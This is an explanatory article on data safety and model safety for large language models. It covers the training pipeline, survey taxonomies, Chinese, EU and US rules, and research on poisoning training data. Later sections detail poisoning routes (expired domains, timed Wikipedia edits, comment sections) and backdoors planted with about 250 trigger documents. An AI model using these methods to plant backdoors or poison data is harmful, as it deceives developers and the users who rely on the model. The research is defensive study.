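# Data safety and model safety in training large AI systems

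## What data safety and model safety mean

Data safety and model safety are two parts of making large AI systems safe to use. Data safety concerns what the training data contains and whether the developer gathered it lawfully and kept it secure. Model safety concerns whether the trained system behaves acceptably, without revealing protected information. Both terms are used most often for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from trillions of words of text and then generate text.

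Anyone with access to a model can check it by asking it questions and studying the answers, but checking the training data requires the developer's cooperation, which is often missing. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models*, a survey by Chua, Li and colleagues (2024), notes that OpenAI said when it released GPT-4 that it would no longer publish details of how it had built the dataset. Checking the data and checking the model can also reveal different faults, because a fault that is obvious in the documents may be hard to see in the model, and vice versa.

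### From a web page to a finished model

A bicycle mechanic might publish a web page explaining how to straighten a buckled wheel, with her phone number at the bottom and adverts down one side. Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives much of the public web, saves a copy, and a developer downloads it along with many other pages. According to *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), raw pages like this often contain navigation text, advertisements and duplicated material, and their quality varies widely.

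The developer therefore cleans the pages. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a paper on building a Turkish language model, describes one way to do this. One program extracts the main text and drops the menus, and another confirms the language. Simple rules then remove pages that look like junk, a masking step hides personal data such as the mechanic's phone number, and a classifier (a small trained model) judges the quality of what remains. Finally, deduplication removes pages that nearly repeat one another.

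Deduplication is a good example of how approximate this cleaning is. In the Turkish project the program breaks each page into overlapping runs of five units of text and computes 112 short fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints match in at least one group. If *s* is the share of their runs that two pages have in common, each fingerprint matches with probability *s*, and the chance of catching the pair is

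1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

The program almost always catches a pair that has nine-tenths of its runs in common. The chance falls to about 56% at seven-tenths and about 5% at one half. If a site had copied the mechanic's instructions into a longer article, the program would probably miss the copy, and a model would then be trained on her words twice.

Training data, also called the corpus, is everything that the developer feeds directly into training, from web text to examples written by hand. A careful developer also keeps its provenance, the record of where each piece came from and what happened to it before training.

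Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, documented the rest of the route in detail by releasing the data, code and intermediate versions of a family of language models built at the Allen Institute for AI. They drew a training mix of about 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from a pool of 9 trillion in cleaned text. A page in the pool might therefore never reach the model. The developers also deliberately repeated some of the text they rated highly.

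Then comes pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The model is in essence a very large formula, and the numbers in it that training adjusts are its weights. Given the opening words of the mechanic's page, the formula assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training nudges the weights so that the token which really does come next gets a higher probability. Over a page of tokens *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the aim is to raise the sum

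Σ log P(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

This sum rises when the model predicts the page well, whether or not the advice about the wheel is right. A page of confident nonsense counts the same way as an accurate one.

The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights and was pretrained on roughly 5.5 trillion tokens, about 170 per weight, so it cannot keep all of that text word for word. It mostly retains patterns, such as how sentences are structured and what people tend to say about spokes. But a model can also store particular passages well enough to reproduce them, which researchers call memorisation. Getting it to output such a passage is called extraction. If the masking step missed the phone number, the number may or may not be recoverable from the model.

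Olmo 3 then goes through two shorter training stages to complete the base model. The first, "midtraining", uses 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and the developers deliberately mixed in instructions and worked reasoning. The second uses long documents to teach the model to handle long inputs. The finished base model can continue a text but does not yet work well as an assistant.

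Post-training makes it one. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, the developers give it pairs of answers, one better than the other, and adjust the weights to favour the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers to a set of prompts, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and the weights change to make answers like those more likely. For mathematics, the procedure can check the result. Ettinger and colleagues applied these methods to their base model with different datasets to produce Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. Training the 32-billion-weight Think model took about 56 days, including nine for post-training. The mechanic's page influenced the weights during the long first part of training, but the finished model does not contain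 it as a page.

### The two definitions, and accidents as against attacks

Data safety applies wherever text enters this process. The example answers, the preference pairs and any ratings from human reviewers are training data, just as the web page is. Chua and colleagues warn that reviewers may expose personal information in their feedback.

Data safety depends partly on where the data came from and partly on what it contains. Establishing whether a company had the right to use the mechanic's page requires a record of how the page was obtained, because the text alone can't show this. Unsafe content includes phone numbers, slurs and phrases that somebody planted. A corpus can be clean in the engineer's sense and still have problems with both provenance and content. Of the steps in *MoganBert-TR*'s chain, only the masking of personal data is evidently meant to protect people, while the rest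 are meant to improve the text.

Model safety concerns what the trained system does in use, such as the advice it gives, the requests it carries out, and the private facts it discloses. China's national standard for generative AI similarly separates its requirements for training data from those for the model.

The word "safety" in both terms can mislead, because many writers distinguish safety from security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety as the property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes and AI security as resilience against "intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations". The paper illustrates the difference with message transmission. Noise on a line may garble a message by accident, and the recipient can detect this with a checksum, a short number computed from the text. A checksum doesn't protect against someone who alters the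 message on purpose, because that person can compute a new one to match. To guard against deliberate changes, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

The same holds for training data. If the mechanic mistypes a figure for spoke tension, that is an accident, and a filter for errors might catch it. Now suppose a stranger edits her page before the crawler arrives, adding an odd phrase followed by text he wants future models to produce. This is data poisoning, which means deliberately adding or altering training data to change what a model learns. If it works, the model may learn a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. Unlike a typing error, the stranger's text can be designed to get past a filter, because he can test it against any public filter beforehand and rewrite it until it passes.

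Accidents and attacks are distinct in principle, but they can cause the same harm. Lin and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is safe in ordinary use but vulnerable to hackers. A hacker who takes it over can cause the crash that the safety engineers worked to prevent. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi et al., 2024) makes the same observation about AI systems in general. This overlap may be why "safety" is still often used in a wider sense that includes attacks. The *International AI Safety Report*, as Lin and colleagues note, counts malicious use as a safety matter, and the surveys that use the terms "data safety" and "model safety" mostly include attacks as well.

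### How published schemes sort the same problems

These surveys differ considerably on what belongs under each heading. Chua and colleagues place toxicity, bias, data privacy and copyright under data safety. They place misinformation, weak evaluation methods, difficulty explaining what a model does, and "inference privacy" (private facts that a model infers on its own) under model safety. Alignment, the effort to make a system's conduct fit human intentions and values, has its own heading. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety*, organize topics by the stages of a model's life and put poisoning and privacy leakage under data safety. *Safety at Scale* (2025), a survey of 574 technical papers, is organized by type of model and then by type of attack. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Data Security in Large Language Models*, cover any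 threat where data is the target, the vehicle or the source, and exclude topics such as model theft.

| Problem | Chua and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | *Safety at Scale* | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | No heading of its own | Data safety | Attack on models, grouped with backdoors | Data risk |
| Leaks of private training data | Data safety | Data safety | Attacks on models: data extraction, membership inference | Data risk |
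| Toxic or harmful text | Data safety | Filtering comes under "pre-training safety" | Not an attack type | Data risk |
| False statements by the model | Model safety | Data safety, where models write training data | Not an attack type | Data risk |
| Bias | Data safety | Data safety, where models write training data | Not an attack type | Data risk |

(Membership inference means working out from a model's responses whether a given item was in its training data.)

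Most of the disagreement comes from sorting faults by different criteria. Chua and colleagues sort by where a fault enters. Their data safety covers challenges "arising from the data used to train the model", and their model safety covers those that come from the training process and the architecture. *Safety at Scale* sorts by where a fault appears, or at least by what the attacker targets. On that view, extracting a phone number from a chatbot is an attack on the model, even though the number came from a web page in the training data.

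But no scheme follows its own rule consistently. Chua and colleagues describe the entries they file under data safety in terms of outputs, such as generating toxic content or leaking private information. They discuss copyright again under model safety, because a model can imitate an artist's work without copying any of it. Wang and colleagues treat the poisoning of pretraining data as a serious threat in one chapter but open the next by saying that pretraining typically involves no active attacks, so they put the filtering of harmful text under a different heading from the filtering of poisoned data. Chua and colleagues also count weak evaluation as a model safety problem, although it is an obstacle to finding harms rather than a harm that a model does to anyone.

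False statements are the most instructive row of the table because they have at least two causes, so a scheme that puts each problem in a single category can only partly account for them. Chen and colleagues count them as a data risk because noisy, incomplete or contaminated text can cause them. Chua and colleagues agree that bad text is one cause, but they argue that a model trained only on fact-checked statements could still say false things. Such a model loses detail because it has to compress far more text than it can hold, and it learns to produce likely sentences, which may not be true. Chua and colleagues base this argument on earlier studies and on the mechanism rather than on their own experiment, but the mechanism follows directly from the pretraining objective.

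### Where a fault enters, where it shows, where to mend it

Google's *SAIF Risk Map*, an online guide to the company's Secure AI Framework, avoids the difficulty by locating each risk in three ways. The framework divides an AI system into data, infrastructure, model and application, as Google's *SAIF Map* shows. For each of fifteen risks, the guide lists which parts introduce it, which make it visible and which can mitigate it. This is more useful than a single label because these are often different parts of the system.

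Poisoning enters through the data, and Google lists several points where it can happen: before collection, during processing and in storage. It need not involve a suspicious document. In RankPoison, an attack on preference data described by Wang and colleagues, the attacker picks out pairs where the preferred answer is the shorter one and swaps the labels. The answers themselves do not change, but the model learns to write longer ones. An inspector who knows what to look for can in principle find poison in the data, but testing the trained model reveals a backdoor only if the test happens to include the trigger. Google's remedy is to clean the data early and control who can alter it. Once training is over, deleting the poisoned page does not change the weights, so the developer has to retrain the model or alter it directly. *Safety at Scale* records that an attacker with access can also plant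 a backdoor by interfering with the training run or editing the weights, so a clean corpus does not rule one out.

Privacy leakage usually begins when a crawler collects a page containing private data, such as a mechanic's phone number, and the masking step misses it. A search of the corpus might find the number, but testing the model will reveal it only if the model memorised it and a tester manages to extract it. The developer can mask the number before training or block it in the outputs afterwards. Some private facts, however, were never stated in the corpus. Chua and colleagues point to studies in which models infer sensitive information, and to one in which researchers asked ChatGPT about people's private lives and alleged affairs and got answers. That last study is weaker evidence of inference because, as Chua and colleagues acknowledge, the answers may have come from rumours in the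 training text. When a model does infer a private fact from harmless information, a search of the corpus will not find that fact in any document. Google lists inferred data as a separate risk from disclosed data, though it proposes nearly the same remedies for both, which are to filter the outputs, test the model, and remove or label data that might lead to either.

Harmful learned behaviour is an unwanted tendency that a model acquires in training, whether or not any single document taught it. It is the hardest of these to locate. Sometimes it comes from documents, as when hateful posts teach a model to write hateful posts. It can also come from judgements about documents. Chua and colleagues imagine reviewers who reliably miss subtle forms of bias; a model that learns from their ratings could become biased in the ways they miss. An inspector who missed the same forms of bias would also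 approve the rated answers. The fault shows when somebody tests the model's behaviour in the right circumstances, but may not show before then. To fix it, a developer can filter the documents or correct the ratings and train again, or train the existing model further.

### The objection that the distinction fails

A sceptic may call the distinction between data safety and model safety mere bookkeeping. Developers compute the weights from the training data, so on this view everything a model does comes from the data, and a fault in the model is only a fault in the data that nobody caught in time. Google concedes something close to this in its guidance on putting the framework into practice, where it says it is true that one might think of data as "encapsulated in the Model element". A sceptic could also argue that there is no data safety apart from model safety, because the danger of a page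 as training material lies in what a model trained on it would do, and nobody can tell that just by reading the page.

The premise is incomplete, because the weights depend on the training objective, the rewards, and the order and length of the training stages as well as on the documents. Olmo 3 offers some evidence, since a single base model became both Think and Instruct, which behave quite differently. The pretraining corpus alone therefore did not determine how the finished system would answer. But the two variants also had different post-training data, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. Olmo 3.1 Think is a closer comparison, because the team made it by continuing their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days after the first release. It performed better, which they attribute to the additional training. They measured abilities such as mathematics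 and coding, so the same case for safety has to rest on other experiments, in which data that looks acceptable yields a harmful model.

Reinforcement learning poses another problem for the sceptic, because the model learns from answers that it writes during training. An inspector could read every prompt in advance and still not see those answers or know which ones the scoring procedure would favour.

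If the training recipe is also fixed, down to the random numbers, the data do determine the weights. Even then, the only general way to learn what a set of documents will produce is to run the training and examine the resulting model, which is a check on the model. Data also raise questions that are separate from how the model behaves. In its guidance, Google accepts that data is part of the model, then asks whether the developer may use the data for that purpose. A model can behave impeccably even if its developer had no right to use the pages it was trained on.

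The objection is right that neither check can be done in isolation. Ettinger and colleagues describe how test questions can end up in a model's midtraining data. A high score may then reflect material the model has already trained on, and in some published work, rewards unrelated to correct answers appeared to improve a model as much as rewards for correct answers. Before testing anything in their own reinforcement learning experiments, they removed material that overlapped with the earlier training data, which they could do only because they had the whole corpus to search.

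## What official rules test in the data and in the model

A government can require a company to search its training data and record what it finds, and China has set out how in unusual detail. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025), a national standard from China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), sets sample sizes and pass marks for both the training data and the model. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and mainly targets services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, but it supports the filing process through which Chinese authorities oversee such services.

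### China's checks on the data

The checks on the data begin with its sources. Before collecting from a source, a provider must take a random sample of the content, and if more than 5% of it is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider may not use that source. The provider must repeat the check after collection. The standard counts a web domain, a data supplier or an entire open dataset as one source, so a website full of hate speech would fail on its own, but an open dataset containing it could pass if such pages made up no more than 5% of the sample.

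The provider then has to filter everything that remains, using methods such as keywords, classifiers and human spot checks. An appendix describes two checks on the result, and the corpus has to pass both. For each type of data, such as text or images, people examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items and must find at least 96% of them acceptable. A program also examines at least 10% of the data and must find at least 98% of it acceptable.

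The machine check has the higher pass mark, but it is not necessarily harder to pass. A corpus in which 4% of the items are bad can pass the machine check only if the program misses at least half of them, so the two marks seem to assume that a program catches far fewer bad items than a person does. The provider may also use the same keywords and classifier for the check as for the filter, in which case the check mostly confirms that the filter ran.

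The standard also covers where training data comes from. A provider needs a licence or other authorisation to use open datasets. For bought data, it needs a contract and evidence from the seller about the data's source, quality and safety. For data that the provider collected itself, an assessor picks at least 1,000 items and looks for collection records such as timestamps. The assessor also checks 100 items for material whose owner had forbidden collection, for example in the file that lists pages web crawlers should not visit. A developer that copied the bicycle mechanic's page would need a record of when and where it did so.

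The rule on personal data is the strictest. An assessor draws at least 4,000 items from the whole corpus, and every item that contains personal information must have the person's consent or meet another condition in Chinese law. If one page in a thousand contained a phone number that met neither requirement, the chance of finding no such page in a random sample of 4,000 would be 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 2%. A developer that trains on web text would therefore almost certainly fail, unless it masked personal details thoroughly or the assessor interpreted the other legal conditions broadly.

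### China's checks on the model

To test the model, an assessor needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 types of risk. A person and a program each judge the model's answers to at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable in each review. The standard defines the model's output as what it produces before any further processing, so a provider should not be able to pass by adding a filter that hides bad answers.

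Two more banks, each with at least 500 questions, test refusals. One contains questions the model should refuse, and the other contains questions on sensitive subjects that it should answer. The assessor draws at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions drawn from the first and no more than 5% of those drawn from the second. Using both banks is sensible, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first.

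However, the standard sets no test or pass mark for backdoors. A provider must regularly inspect its model for them and deal with any it finds, for example by fine-tuning or by machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model to behave as if it had never learned from certain data. The assessor reads the provider's technical plans and records to confirm that it has a method and has used it, but these documents could look similar whether the search was thorough or superficial.

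| Check | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Sampling margin at the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items per type of data | 96% acceptable | ±0.6 points |
| Training data, by machine | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable | Negligible for a large corpus |
| Outputs, by hand and by machine | 1,000 questions each | 90% acceptable | ±1.9 points |
| Questions to refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused | ±2.5 points |
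| Questions to answer | 300 | At most 5% refused | ±2.5 points |
| Backdoors | None given | Records of inspection exist | Does not apply |

### What a pass shows

Suppose reviewers find 3,840 of 4,000 items acceptable, which is exactly 96%. If the sample is random and the labels are right, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.96 × 0.04 / 4,000) ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6 percentage points. The true share then probably lies between 95.4% and 96.6%. The size of the corpus hardly matters, so 4,000 items serve about as well for a billion pages as for a million. In a corpus of a billion pages, this result would mean that somewhere between 34 million and 46 million are unacceptable by the standard's own definition, and the corpus would still pass.

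The sample is large enough for its purpose. A corpus that is 95.5% acceptable would pass by chance about 7% of the time, and one that is 95% acceptable would pass about 0.2% of the time.

Labeling mistakes are a bigger worry than chance variation in the sample. If reviewers overlook a quarter of the bad items, a reported rate of 4% means a true rate of about 5.3%, and a larger sample would not correct this. The machine check has the same problem, because it covers so much data that nearly all its error comes from the program's mistakes. The sample must also come from the whole corpus, not just a cleaner part of it. Even a perfect random sample will probably miss a few hundred planted pages in a billion.

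The margins for the model need more careful interpretation because they apply to the question bank, not to the questions people ask in practice. They also assume a bank much larger than the sample. With banks of the minimum size, they shrink to about 1.3 points for outputs and 1.6 for refusals. A score of 90% does not mean that one in ten ordinary conversations goes wrong, since most users never ask about the listed risks. The score also sets no upper limit on what a determined user could get from the model.

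The standard has no separate pass mark for each risk, so a model can also fail completely in one area without the average showing it. Each of the 17 political and discrimination risks needs only 50 questions, or 2.5% of a 2,000-question bank. A model could give an unacceptable answer to every question about three of these risks, such as ethnic, gender and age discrimination, and still score about 92.5% if it answered everything else well.

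Another difficulty is that a provider could train a model on the same questions used in its final assessment. The standard suggests that providers build a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model and then test the model again, but it has no rule that keeps these questions out of the bank for the final assessment. A similar problem can occur when test questions end up in midtraining data.

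### Who decides what is safe

All of these percentages depend on the list of 31 risks. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern other people's rights, including privacy. Two cover inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information, and apply to the model's output but not to the training data. The remaining eight are listed as violations of "socialist core values". They include promoting terrorism and violence, but also inciting the overthrow of the socialist system and harming the national image.

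A text that criticises the government could therefore count as unsafe data, and a model could fail for repeating the criticism. The model can't avoid politics, because the questions it must answer include some on China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated the standard. Its introduction to a draft of a companion rule, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), describes "safety" in that draft as including the censorship of content that criticises Communist Party rule or shows China in an unflattering light.

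A reader who rejects this definition can still learn something from a pass, but only about some of the listed risks. The overall score does not show how the model did on privacy or discrimination alone, so that reader would need the results for each risk.

The list also omits some dangers that an earlier version of the standard mentioned. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, told providers to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help somebody create biological or chemical weapons. The 2025 standard has no such clause, so a model can pass without any dedicated test for those dangers.

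It is unclear how strictly anyone applies the standard. The 5% limit on sources and the 90% mark for outputs are in its main text, but the other pass marks are in an appendix labelled "for reference". Under the 2024 version, a provider filing a service was expected to submit an assessment report, which it could write itself or hire an outside firm to write. The final companion standard, SAMR's *生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025), covers the security of pretraining and fine-tuning data and is also meant for both self-assessment and outside assessment. The translators of SAMR's main standard write that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" in the Chinese industry. Their doubt seems most justified for personal data, where the strict reading would rule out much ordinary web text.

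### What the European Union requires

The EU AI Act also has rules for both data and models, but it sets no comparable pass marks. Article 10 requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to use datasets that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, and to check them for harmful biases. Article 15 requires the finished system to be accurate, robust and secure. It also covers protection against data poisoning, so the Act treats poisoning as a system security problem even though it enters through the data.

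Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The Act's general date of application remained 2 August 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026). The amending law attributes the difficulty of complying partly to delays in technical standards, which are supposed to turn phrases such as "sufficiently representative" into something that an engineer can check.

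The main evidence for a high-risk system is its technical documentation, which must show that the system meets the requirements and give authorities enough information to judge. For some systems, an independent body also checks compliance before the product goes on sale. A system that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply. For the cybersecurity part of Article 15, the provider can instead rely on meeting certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Authorities can therefore accept a good deal of evidence without examining the corpus or the weights.

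Checking for bias can conflict with protecting privacy. To find out whether a recruitment system treats ethnic groups differently, a provider may need to know the ethnicity of the people in its data. A new Article 4a permits the use of such sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The provider must restrict access to the sensitive data, record why it was necessary, and delete it when the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

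Large language models come under a different part of the Act, which covers "general-purpose" models and has applied since August 2025. Article 53 requires developers to document how they trained and tested the model, to have a policy for complying with copyright law, and to publish a summary of the training content. Outsiders can learn something about the corpus from the summary, but they cannot use it to search for the mechanic's page. Article 55 adds duties for developers of the most capable models, which the Act classifies as posing "systemic risk". They must evaluate the model (including by deliberately attacking it), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

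A developer can point to a code of practice as evidence that it meets these duties, and the European Union's amending law requires the European Commission to publish its view on whether such codes are adequate. The same law gives the Commission's AI Office new powers over many systems whose provider also built the underlying model. The office can order a company to give access to its system, explain how it works and preserve data and documents relevant to compliance. That could produce much better evidence than a published summary, but only if the office chooses to investigate. Data protection and copyright law also apply, and there have been rulings on trained models under both.

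One new prohibition tests the model but lets developers work on the data to comply. From 2 December 2026, a provider may not put on the EU market a system that foreseeably and repeatably generates sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the system has reasonable safeguards. The amending law's introduction mentions data cleaning, refusal training and output filters as possible safeguards. Cleaning the data would count in a provider's favour, but the test is whether the safeguards reliably prevent the images.

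### American guidance and the NIST taxonomy

In 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It imposes no duties and sets no pass-or-fail test, but it describes what an attacker must control. Data poisoning requires some control over the training data, while model poisoning requires control over the model's parameters. Membership inference and data extraction may require only the ability to send the model questions. An inspector can use these distinctions to identify what a check would miss, such as edits to the parameters when the check covers only the data.

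American agencies have also given practical advice on the data itself. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) is voluntary joint guidance from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In its announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA "encouraged" defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance.

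Most of the advice concerns provenance and tampering. Organisations should record where data came from, control who can change it and have each person who revises a dataset sign the revision digitally. They should also use cryptographic hashes as checksums. A matching hash is good evidence that a file has not changed since the hash was first computed, unless an attacker could have replaced the stored hash too. It does not show that the contents were safe to begin with.

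An organisation that uses a model somebody else trained often has no dataset to inspect. The guidance recommends that the developer certify that the training data contained no *known* compromised data, but a developer that never looked for poisoned data could honestly sign that certificate. NSA and its partners partly address this by saying that developers should ideally provide test results showing how well their filters work. They also concede that nobody can yet prescribe precise methods for filtering web-scale data, and call such filtering "a best-effort endeavor".

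The guidance covers the model in less depth than the data. It recommends security testing before release and monitoring of inputs and outputs afterwards, but doesn't define what counts as a pass. It suggests that a gradual decline in performance probably means the world has changed since training, while a sudden decline is more likely to mean an attack. That may help detect crude poisoning, but not a backdoor whose trigger nobody has used yet.

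The agencies' advice is strictest for web-crawled data. A web page can change at any time for legitimate reasons, and there is usually no trusted original to compare it with. The agencies suggest relying on information that appears on many sites, since an attacker would then have to alter many of them. They advise that an organisation that lacks the resources to check such data properly should not use it until there is a better way to establish trust.

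## Keeping poisoned documents out of the training data

An attacker can poison a corpus without breaking into the developer's computers. Developers copy much of their training data from websites that other people control, and they may copy a page long after anyone last checked it.

### How an outsider's text gets in

Publishers of large image datasets often release a list of web addresses and captions instead of the images, because storage costs, privacy and copyright make it hard to distribute the files. Each user then downloads the images from the original sites, which may have changed by then. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker could exploit this delay. Website owners often let their domains expire, and whoever buys an expired domain controls what later users download from it. For $60, an attacker could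 have bought domains hosting 0.01% of the about 400 million captioned images listed in LAION-400M.

The researchers bought several such domains and served no images from them. Over six months, they logged more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on the result. The replacements made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. The researchers looked for signs of a real attack of this kind in two of the datasets and found none.

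Wikipedia has a different weakness because developers train on periodic snapshots, not the live site. Volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, but a malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in that copy permanently. The snapshots ran on a predictable schedule, and Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who timed edits to it could poison 6.5% of English articles. They call this estimate conservative, but it leaves out protections such as blocking an editor who makes too many changes. Many of the other language editions they studied were easier to poison.

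The researchers warned the publishers, who then added cryptographic hashes of the image files to six datasets. The researchers added a hash-checking option to the most popular download tool. However, three large datasets released after the paper first came out had no such hashes. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the problem with the snapshots.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied public comment sections, where anybody may be able to add text to somebody else's page without buying a domain or timing an edit. They scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl archive and replaced real comments with planted ones in their own copies. They then ran the pages through cleaning steps from Dolma 3, the training corpus for Olmo 3.

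| Stage | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% of all pages |
| Comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| Page passes simple rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |
| All stages together | 0.13% of all pages |

The last three filters together removed about 94% of the pages that reached them. Pages with ordinary comments got through only slightly more often (7.2%) than pages with planted comments (5.5%), so the filters were not removing pages because they were poisoned. The final 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, though an attacker would have to comment on every page that has comments to reach that share. Graf and colleagues note that they may have overestimated the number of vulnerable pages, since some sites block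 automated posting in ways that a saved copy doesn't show. No planted advertisements got through, because the crawler's saved copy of a page usually doesn't include the text of adverts.

Fine-tuning data has fewer entry points, but the people who write it have more direct access. Developers often buy example answers from contractors or collect them from volunteers, and an attacker could join either group. Researchers have studied the practicality of this attack much less than they have studied web poisoning.

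### How few documents are enough

Earlier experiments on pretraining assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models are harder to poison because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage.

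Researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per weight. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount. In each of these eight settings, they mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and trained three models with each number, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and a stretch of random tokens. They intended this to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

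To measure success, the researchers compared the perplexity of what the models wrote with and without the trigger. For a text of *n* tokens, perplexity is

exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log P(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁))

If every token in a text has a probability of 1 in 50, the text's perplexity is 50. Gibberish has a very high perplexity because almost none of its tokens are likely to follow the tokens before them. Souly and colleagues counted an increase in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack.

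The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and the increase with 250 was above 200 at the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Under the older assumption that an attacker must poison 0.1% of the training data, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

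One possible explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. Another is that clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to teach the model a different response to it.

The researchers then tried another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from halfway through its original run, and varied the share of poisoned text from 0.1% to 5%. Again, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. When they packed many of these examples into the same training step, the model needed more of them to learn the behaviour, perhaps because it had fewer separate updates to learn from.

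Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chatbot model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. Without the trigger, the poisoned Llama models still refused harmful requests and did about as well as clean ones on standard tests.

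The 250-document result may not hold for every model or every kind of poison. The researchers planted only simple backdoors during pretraining, and a more complicated behaviour might need more examples. Their largest model had 13 billion weights and was trained on far less text per weight than the larger Olmo 3 model, which had 170 tokens per weight. The language-switching backdoor also faded slowly when training continued on clean text, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. Whether backdoors survive post-training is a separate question that requires checks on the trained model. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) examines the question of scale with the same two kinds of poison, gibberish and switched languages.

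Even so, a defender should count poisoned documents and not just measure their share of the corpus. Graf and colleagues combine the figure of 250 with their own survival rates and estimate that an attacker would have to target between 100,000 and a million web pages. This estimate may be too low. Their planted comments averaged 37.5 words, whereas the poisoned documents in the earlier experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, and neither study shows that 250 short comments would have the same effect.

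Researchers trained models to favour one company over another, such as Citroen over Renault, by adding short questions and answers that praised it to the training data. When these made up 0.001% of the training tokens, a base model with 1.3 billion weights preferred the praised company in 63.7% of test pairs, compared with 52.5% for a model trained without them. Ordinary fine-tuning then removed most of the difference.

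### Poison that reads like ordinary text

Planted text can also teach a model false claims without any trigger. Alber and colleagues (2025) tested this with medical misinformation in the Pile, a public training dataset. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that in the part of the study on vaccines, the researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with 2,000 false articles written by an AI system, and harmful content in the model's answers rose by 4.8%.

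The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard language benchmarks, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the work took place, also reports that common tests for medical models did not detect the poisoning. A developer who relied on these scores would have had no reason to search the corpus.

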